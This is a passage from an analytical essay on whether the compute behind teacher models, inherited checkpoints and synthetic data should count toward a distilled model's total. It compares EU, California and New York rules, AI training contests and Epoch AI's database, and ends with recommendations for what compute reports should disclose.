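Counting a checkpoint's compute doesn't necessarily make the company that fine-tunes it responsible for the result. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Its *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Each of the fine-tuned and pruned models compared earlier, from s1-32B to TraceNAS, used about 1% of its checkpoint's compute or less. The rule protects small developers from taking on a large company's legal duties when they adapt its model.

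When a company keeps developing its own model, by contrast, the Commission treats all work after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It also mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. So if a company distils its own large model into a small one, it is unclear whether the student is a new model or a version of the teacher that carries the teacher's legal duties.

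### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

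The definition doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. It lists what the total must include without excluding anything else, so a regulator could argue that generating training data counts too, though the definition doesn't clearly require it.

The compute used to train an inherited checkpoint probably counts toward the model's total. But SB 53 treats a company as a "frontier developer" only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. So a small team that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably has no duties as a frontier developer.

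#### New York's distillation rule

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. It also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate bill defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

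This rule stopped a developer from avoiding the law by distilling a frontier model into a smaller one. It also didn't require dividing the teacher's compute among its students, because all that mattered about the teacher was whether it was a frontier model. But regulators would still have needed to identify the teacher and decide whether the student's capabilities were similar enough. It is also unclear whether on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts, counts as supervised learning.

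The distillation rule never took effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act drops the distillation rule and the dollar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition of counted compute as California.

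#### What the narrower definition leaves out

Both states' definitions may leave out some leading models. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10²⁶ FLOP. If his account includes all the compute that California counts, those models aren't legally frontier models, and SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for each one. Adding the compute for synthetic data might put some of them over the threshold, but outsiders don't have the figures to check.

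California's definition could change, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider how simple the definition is, whether developers can tell in advance that it will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Verification would be harder if the definition counted teacher-model compute.

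### Contests

Contest organisers can control what entrants use, so they often don't need to count upstream compute at all.

**MLPerf Training**, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how quickly a computer system can train a given model to a given quality. In its "closed" division, entrants must use the same model and data, so they can't get a faster time by using better data or a teacher model. This makes it a fair comparison of chips and software.

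Some MLPerf tests start from a checkpoint. One that MLCommons introduced in 2024 fine-tunes Llama 2 70B, which took Meta about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain. The measured time excludes this pretraining. That is fair because every entrant starts from the same weights, but the winning time doesn't measure how long it takes to train such a model from scratch.

**The BabyLM challenge** asks researchers to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Its two main tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words. Entrants in these tracks must train any teacher model or text generator within the same word limit, because the challenge is meant to study learning from limited text, and a teacher trained on trillions of words would defeat that purpose.

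Baby Llama, a 2023 entry to the BabyLM Challenge, shows how a limit on training text differs from a limit on compute. Its 58-million-parameter student learned from two teachers, with 705 million and 360 million parameters. Together the teachers were 18 times the student's size, so they needed about 18 times as much compute to process each word. The rules allowed this because the teachers had trained only on the same 10-million-word collection as the student. In 2025, the organisers also limited training to ten passes over the data and added a track in which the student can learn by exchanging text with an outside model.

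**The NanoGPT speedrun**, which Gundlach used to estimate algorithmic progress, compares training methods. Entrants race to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen FineWeb text using eight H100 chips. They can change the network and the training method, but they have to use the same training text and start from random weights. The recorded time excludes preparing FineWeb, which is the same for everyone, and the trial runs that entrants used to find a faster method.

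### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI can only record what developers disclose about the models in its database. The database has one column for the base model of each fine-tuned model and another for the compute used in fine-tuning, so users can trace the base model and decide whether to count its training compute.

There is no equivalent column for a teacher model's compute or for the compute used to generate synthetic data. Researchers who want to exclude distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did, have to identify them some other way.

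The table compares the rules on the four main kinds of upstream compute. For BabyLM, "text counts" means the words a model trained on use up part of the entrant's word limit.

| Rule | Training the teacher | Running the teacher | Inherited checkpoint | Generating synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ threshold | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless public |
| EU, 10²³ threshold | No | No | Unclear | No |
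| California and New York | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably | Not mentioned |
| MLPerf, closed division | No teacher allowed | No teacher allowed | Not timed; same for everyone | Data is fixed |
| BabyLM, main tracks | Teacher's text counts | No | Checkpoint's text counts | Generator's text counts |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Not timed | Timed if used | Not allowed | Data is fixed |
| Epoch AI's database | No column | No column | Recorded separately | No column |

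### Principles for better accounting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for regulators who use compute or cost to decide which models need more oversight, but don't recommend particular thresholds. The principles are meant to make compute and cost totals hard to game, avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, and let different companies and jurisdictions apply the rules consistently.

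The EU guidelines do fairly well on the second aim. Developers don't have to count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so extra testing can't push a model over the threshold. Safety training counts in both the EU and California because it changes the model's parameters. This could discourage safety training when a model is just below a threshold, although such training usually takes a small share of the total compute.

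The laws are worse at preventing gaming. In both the EU and California, a developer can lower a model's compute total by shifting compute from the final training run to training a teacher model. California's definition may also let developers leave out the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The same model can also have different totals in California and the EU.

### One student under three laws

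Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter teacher on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the company keeps half of those tokens. It then trains a 3-billion-parameter student on the 500 billion tokens it kept and 1.5 trillion tokens of web text, which takes 3.6 × 10²² FLOP.

If the student is a new model rather than a version of the teacher, its totals under current law are:

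| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Final run | 3.6 × 10²² |
| EU, 10²³ threshold | Final run | 3.6 × 10²² |
| EU, 10²⁵ threshold, synthetic data published | Final run | 3.6 × 10²² |
| EU, 10²⁵ threshold, synthetic data private | Final run and all of the teacher's writing | 2.4 × 10²³ |

Keeping the data private makes the cumulative total under the EU's rules 6.6 times as large. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, so the choice of what to count matters much more here than the precision of the estimate.

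The student is below all the current thresholds, but the Commission could still treat it as a general-purpose model if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The AI Office's draft set the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP, which the student would have exceeded.

The result changes if the company makes the student by pruning the teacher, then trains it on the same data. The student inherits the teacher's weights, so its cumulative total under the EU guidelines rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. If a different company did the pruning, that company probably wouldn't become the provider, because its training run would take only 0.3% of the teacher's compute.

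New York's original distillation rule wouldn't have covered the student either, because the teacher used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with a frontier teacher, the student would have cost far less than the rule's $5 million threshold. At $2 per H100 chip-hour, with chips running at 40% of peak speed, the final run costs about $50,000, or about $330,000 including the cost of generating text with the teacher. At the same rates, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's final run used, so the rule would have applied only to fairly large distilled models.

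## Should upstream compute count?

Regulators can decide which compute counts by writing a definition, but researchers have to argue for theirs. Much of the disagreement arises because some people want to know how much compute a model took to make, while others want to know how much it would take to make the next one like it.

### Ignore it

The case for ignoring upstream compute is strongest for catch-up progress, and Aaron Scher makes it in defence of the MIRI estimate. At least one model already has the capability that later developers are trying to match. They will normally train on that model's outputs and use it to help with their research and engineering. An estimate that excluded this help would describe conditions that developers rarely face, so Scher calls it "unprincipled" to exclude distilled models.

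Using models for research and engineering complicates the case for counting teacher compute. If a model wrote a student's training data, its compute seems relevant. But hardly anyone would add that compute to the student's total if the model had written the training software instead, although the student may have depended on the model's work just as much.

Scher's argument justifies leaving out the compute for training the teacher, but not the compute for running it, which a follower has to provide. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small language models on a collection of books, using teachers of three sizes. Distillation got more out of the same text, but with two of the three teachers it was less compute-efficient than ordinary training once the teacher's forward passes were counted. A better version of this position would therefore count only the compute the follower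 adds, including the compute for running the teacher.

Scher acknowledges that developers can withdraw access to a teacher, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. But developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Restrictions therefore matter most for the newest capabilities, and much less for those that open models already have.

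Someone has to train the teacher before a follower can learn from it. That doesn't change how much compute the follower uses, but it limits what can be concluded from the catch-up rate. If the leading developers stopped training stronger models, followers would eventually run out of better teachers, and the rate would probably fall.

### Count it in full

An efficiency claim means that a certain amount of compute is enough to reach a certain score. If the student model couldn't have reached the score without its teacher, the student's own compute wasn't enough. On this view, the total should include the teacher's compute too.

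Casper and colleagues apply this reasoning to regulation and want developers to count all compute used upstream of the final system. Otherwise, a developer could make a model's training compute look small by moving most of the work into a teacher, which they call the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose $6 million figure leaves out R1. That is a weak example, since R1's training would probably add only about 5% to V3's total. But the loophole can hide much more, as in the earlier example of a 1-billion-parameter student and a 10-billion-parameter teacher, where training and running the teacher takes 99% of the compute.

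The weakest step in the argument for counting teacher compute is the assumption that the student needed the teacher. Often the student would reach most of its score without one. DeiT-B scored 81.8% on ImageNet without a teacher and 83.4% with one, so a full count adds all of the teacher's compute for a gain of 1.6 points. Developers could show how much the teacher contributed by also publishing the score without it.

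Once a teacher model has been trained, the compute used to train it can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect a developer's choice between distillation and ordinary training. This doesn't mean the distilled model took less compute to produce, and the teacher's training compute still matters to the choice if the developer would have to build the teacher first.

Full totals can also count the same compute twice, even within one model's history. The published R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and an internal version of R1 generated training examples for the finished V3. If the internal version also started from V3-Base, a full total for the finished V3 could count V3-Base's compute once through its weights and again through its teacher.

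#### Where does a full count stop?

The teacher may have had teachers of its own, and behind them is text that people wrote, which has no compute figure. This regress is less serious than it sounds if older models took much less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the growth in pretraining compute at four to five times a year. If each model in a chain took a fifth as much compute as the one that learned from it, all the earlier generations together add only 25%:

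1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + ... = 1/4

When a small student model learns from a large teacher, the teacher's training run is much bigger than the student's. Training runs further upstream are usually smaller, so a count that goes back as far as the largest run includes most of the compute.

Total compute, including upstream models, depends on how fast training runs grow. If each model took half as much compute as its successor, the earlier generations would double the total. The total also grows quickly when models learn from several others. If each model had five separate teachers, each trained with a fifth as much compute, every earlier generation would add as much compute as the final run.

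Casper and colleagues leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that the developer got for free, because their development is often poorly documented and because anyone can use them. To prevent abuse, they suggest that regulators might still count resources that the developer released shortly beforehand, such as within six months of starting work on the new model. This is a workable compromise for regulation, but it means that two identical student models can have very different totals, depending on who built the teacher.

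### Share it out

A teacher often has many uses, and perhaps no single one would have justified building it. The argument for amortising is that everyone who benefits from the teacher should count a share of the compute used to build it. The shares then add up to the compute developers used, whereas counting the full amount for every use gives a larger total.

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured how much difference this makes, using electricity instead of operations. (This is Katherine Lambert, not Nathan Lambert.) They fine-tuned students of three sizes, with and without a 32-billion-parameter teacher. They stored the teacher's probabilities so that several students could use them. Students with a teacher stopped improving sooner, which saved some energy, and the number of students needed to repay the cost of running the teacher is:

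students to break even = energy for running the teacher ÷ energy saved per student

In the main distillation experiment, running the teacher took 11.0 kilowatt-hours. A student's quality score is its score as a fraction of the teacher's, averaged over five tests.

| Student's parameters | Ordinary training (kWh) | Training with teacher (kWh) | Students to break even | Quality without teacher | Quality with teacher |
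|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.3 | 5.2 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 18.5 | 16.4 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 13 billion | 33.2 | 30.1 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Distillation seems to start saving energy with fewer students when the students are larger, but these larger students also scored much worse than students trained without a teacher. This is therefore not an energy saving at a fixed score, however many students share the teacher. Only the smallest students give a fair comparison, and ten of them have to share a teacher before distillation uses less energy. That number would be higher if the figures included the energy used to train the teacher.

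The main objection to amortising is that nobody knows at release how many students a teacher will have. A developer could estimate the number, as accountants estimate a machine's working life to spread its cost, but a developer who wants a low figure can choose a high estimate. Publishing the formula is safer because readers can put in their own number of students. For the 1-billion-parameter student, the total is 2.6 × 10²¹ + (6 × 10²² ÷ number of students).

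The result also depends on how developers divide up the teacher's training compute. Suppose the teacher also serves the public and processes 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, including 100 billion for this student. Dividing by tokens assigns the student 1% of the teacher's training compute, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If developers instead divide it equally among three students, this student's share is 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 33 times as much.

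If 10,000 students share a teacher, each is assigned 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of the teacher's training compute, about 0.2% of the student's other compute. Amortising over many students therefore gives nearly the same total as counting only the compute each student adds. That total is reasonable for budgeting, because one student more or less won't determine whether anyone builds the teacher, but it is a poor measure of how much students depend on the teacher, since all 10,000 still needed it.

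### Drop the affected models

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to measure how capability depends on the compute used in the final training run. A teacher can raise a student's capability without adding to that compute, so a line fitted to distilled and non-distilled models together would mix the effect of compute with the effect of teachers. Excluding distilled models avoids this problem and the need to estimate the teachers' training compute.

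Researchers can exclude models only if they know which ones to drop, and Ho and colleagues often didn't. Synthetic data makes the decision harder because models use it to different degrees. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, Epoch AI says generating the synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. Researchers would have to decide whether that is enough to exclude a model. A strict rule might leave very few recent models, while a lenient one would keep models with uncounted upstream compute.

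Excluding models trained with a teacher also penalizes openness, because researchers can exclude a model only if its developer discloses the teacher. The remaining data could then include many models with undisclosed teachers.

### Can distillation push the frontier forward?

Most efficiency improvements let a developer either reach the same capability with less compute or reach greater capability with the same compute. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that distillation allows only the first. Suppose the largest training run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation could help a smaller run match the resulting model, but it wouldn't help another run of 10²⁵ FLOP surpass it. If Ho is right, forecasters who multiply growing compute budgets by an efficiency rate that includes distillation will overestimate progress at the frontier.

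DeepSeek's students fit this argument. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, while Epoch AI lists scores of 72.6% for its student with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% for the one with 7 billion and 28.9% for the one with 1.5 billion. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, also says the teacher's ability largely limits the student's. It suggests developers at the frontier might need reinforcement learning, since they have no stronger teacher.

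Students sometimes beat their teachers. This happened in some experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, and DeiT-B beat its teacher by half a point. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), Alibaba's original Qwen3-4B learned from a version that had received further reinforcement learning, and beat that teacher on all five benchmarks. The paper also reports that a smaller student can outperform a larger teacher.

Besides having the student imitate the teacher, however, their method scores the student's own answers and uses the scores to decide which of the teacher's signals the student should follow more closely. The student therefore learns partly from its own successes and failures, which is close to what *SERA* recommends at the frontier.

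#### Learning from weaker models

A frontier developer usually has an older, weaker model available, so it matters whether a weak teacher can help a stronger student. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that copying a weaker model directly holds the student back. The researchers instead create a teacher by taking two weaker models, one better than the other at a particular skill, and applying the difference between them to the student's base model.

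Lu and Liu (2026) found in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that directly imitating a weaker teacher can also help if the student keeps learning from the original text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. One teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, averaged 37.8% on 15 tests, while the student trained without a teacher averaged 40.1%. Learning from this teacher still improved the student's results by an average of 1.3%, or about half a point, but made the student slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

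The gain looks less useful once the teacher's compute counts. Training this teacher and running it over the student's text takes about 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 38% of the student's own compute. In Lu and Liu's results, an ordinary model of the student's size scored 41.9% after 80 billion tokens, which takes 60% more compute than 50 billion. If the improvement is roughly proportional, spending the teacher's 38% on more text would raise the score by about a point, twice as much as the teacher did. If the teacher already exists, running it takes 14% more compute, and the two options come out about equal. (These differences are small enough that chance could matter.)

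A stronger teacher wasn't always better either. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, gave the best test results, an average improvement of 4.3%. An 8-billion-parameter teacher with the same amount of training gave 2.8%.

Ho's argument therefore holds best for student models that only imitate their teachers. Older models can still help train frontier models, especially if the developer already has them and is short of good new text. The available experiments used small models, so they don't show how much older models would help in the largest training runs.

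### One student, three developers

Suppose three developers each make the same 1-billion-parameter student from the earlier example, with the same 10-billion-parameter teacher:

- **A developer starting with no models** trains the teacher for this student alone and has no other use for it.
- **A follower** downloads the teacher, which another company has published for free.
- **A large company** uses a teacher it has trained but not released, and distils it into four students.

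If 1,000 students use the published teacher, the totals are:

| | No models to start with | Free open-weight teacher | Own unreleased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the developer itself used | 6.26 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 6.26 × 10²² |
| Total with the teacher's training shared equally | 6.26 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²² |
| Compute another developer would need to repeat it | Up to 6.26 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²¹ | Up to 6.26 × 10²² |

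The final run uses 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in every case, but that figure misrepresents how much compute the first developer used. That developer shares its teacher with no one, so amortising the teacher's compute gives the same total as counting it in full.

Counting the teacher's training would exaggerate the compute the follower needs to make the student. The follower didn't have to train the teacher, and neither will the next developer who downloads it. Casper and colleagues' exemption for free resources also excludes the teacher's training.

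The large company's case is the hardest, and it is common. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, which it hadn't released at the time. The added compute is the right figure for the company to use when deciding whether to train a fifth student. Outsiders who see only that figure would badly underestimate the compute they need, because they can't use the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher in full here, since the company built it and never made it freely available.

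When the teacher is private, the last row gives an upper limit on the compute another developer would need, since they may find a method that uses less. If the company sells access to the student, others can also train on the student's outputs, so keeping the teacher secret would protect only part of the company's lead.

### Which rule suits which question?

For estimating how quickly a capability will spread, the best measure counts only the compute that other developers must add, starting from the date when they can use a suitable teacher model. Researchers should estimate the rate of spread separately for capabilities that open-weight models have and those available only from closed models, because a company can cut off access to a closed model.

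**How capable will the best models become?** To estimate how capability rises with compute, it makes sense to leave out models that learned from equal or stronger ones, where researchers can identify them. Models with older, weaker teachers can stay, because the next frontier developer will probably have such teachers too. For compute budgets, forecasters should count each of a developer's runs once, since training a teacher or generating synthetic data uses chips that could have gone to the final run.

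Some evidence suggests that the frontier needs its own estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Behind the frontier, shared algorithmic progress and individual developers' techniques mattered much more. But some of the apparent effect of developers' techniques could come from undisclosed teacher models.

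To compare two training methods fairly, researchers should give both the same teacher, checkpoint and data, as Agarwal and colleagues advise, or give them none of these. The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to this, so *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's analysis of the speedrun, measures the gains from new methods more cleanly than the benchmark estimates that show faster progress. Researchers should compare distillation itself with ordinary training that gets the same total compute, including the teacher's.

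Data that a method generates for itself should count as part of the method. A commenter on Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its games were synthetic data, but the algorithm generated them, so they should be credited to the algorithm, and the compute used to play them should be included in the total.

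The commenter also describes a case where credit for an improvement can't be divided. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs both the problems and the training method, and neither is much use for this purpose without the other. A full compute count would measure the total compute used, but not how much of the improvement came from each part.

### What should a report disclose?

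A developer can use different counting rules for different readers. Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing figures for the student model alone and for the whole process, along with any assumptions about reuse. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised account that describes each activity, shows the calculation, and justifies any estimates or exemptions.

A useful report would include:

- the student's parameters (active parameters, for a mixture-of-experts model), its training tokens including repeats, and the compute for the final run;
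- the exact version of any starting checkpoint, and the compute used to train it;
- every model that taught the student, wrote or filtered its data, or scored its answers, with its size, its training compute, and whether it was free, bought or built in-house;
- how many tokens each of those models read and wrote, including discarded output;
- how many other models share each upstream cost, and the date of that count;
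- the student's score without the teacher or synthetic data, from an otherwise similar run;
- the money or hours spent on data made by people;
- anything left out, such as failed runs, and how uncertain the estimates are.

Some upstream compute will be secret or unknown, particularly the compute used to train another company's closed model. The developer can still name the model and write "unknown", or put a plus sign after the total, as the ELECTRA paper does. The number of tokens the teacher generated is often easier to report, because the developer ran the teacher or paid for its output.

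The main entry for the 1-billion-parameter student could be one sentence stating that the final run took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and that the teacher had 10 billion parameters, was trained on 1 trillion tokens, processed 100 billion tokens for this student, and has taught 20 students so far. Readers can then calculate a total that excludes the teacher's training compute, divides it among the students, or counts it in full.
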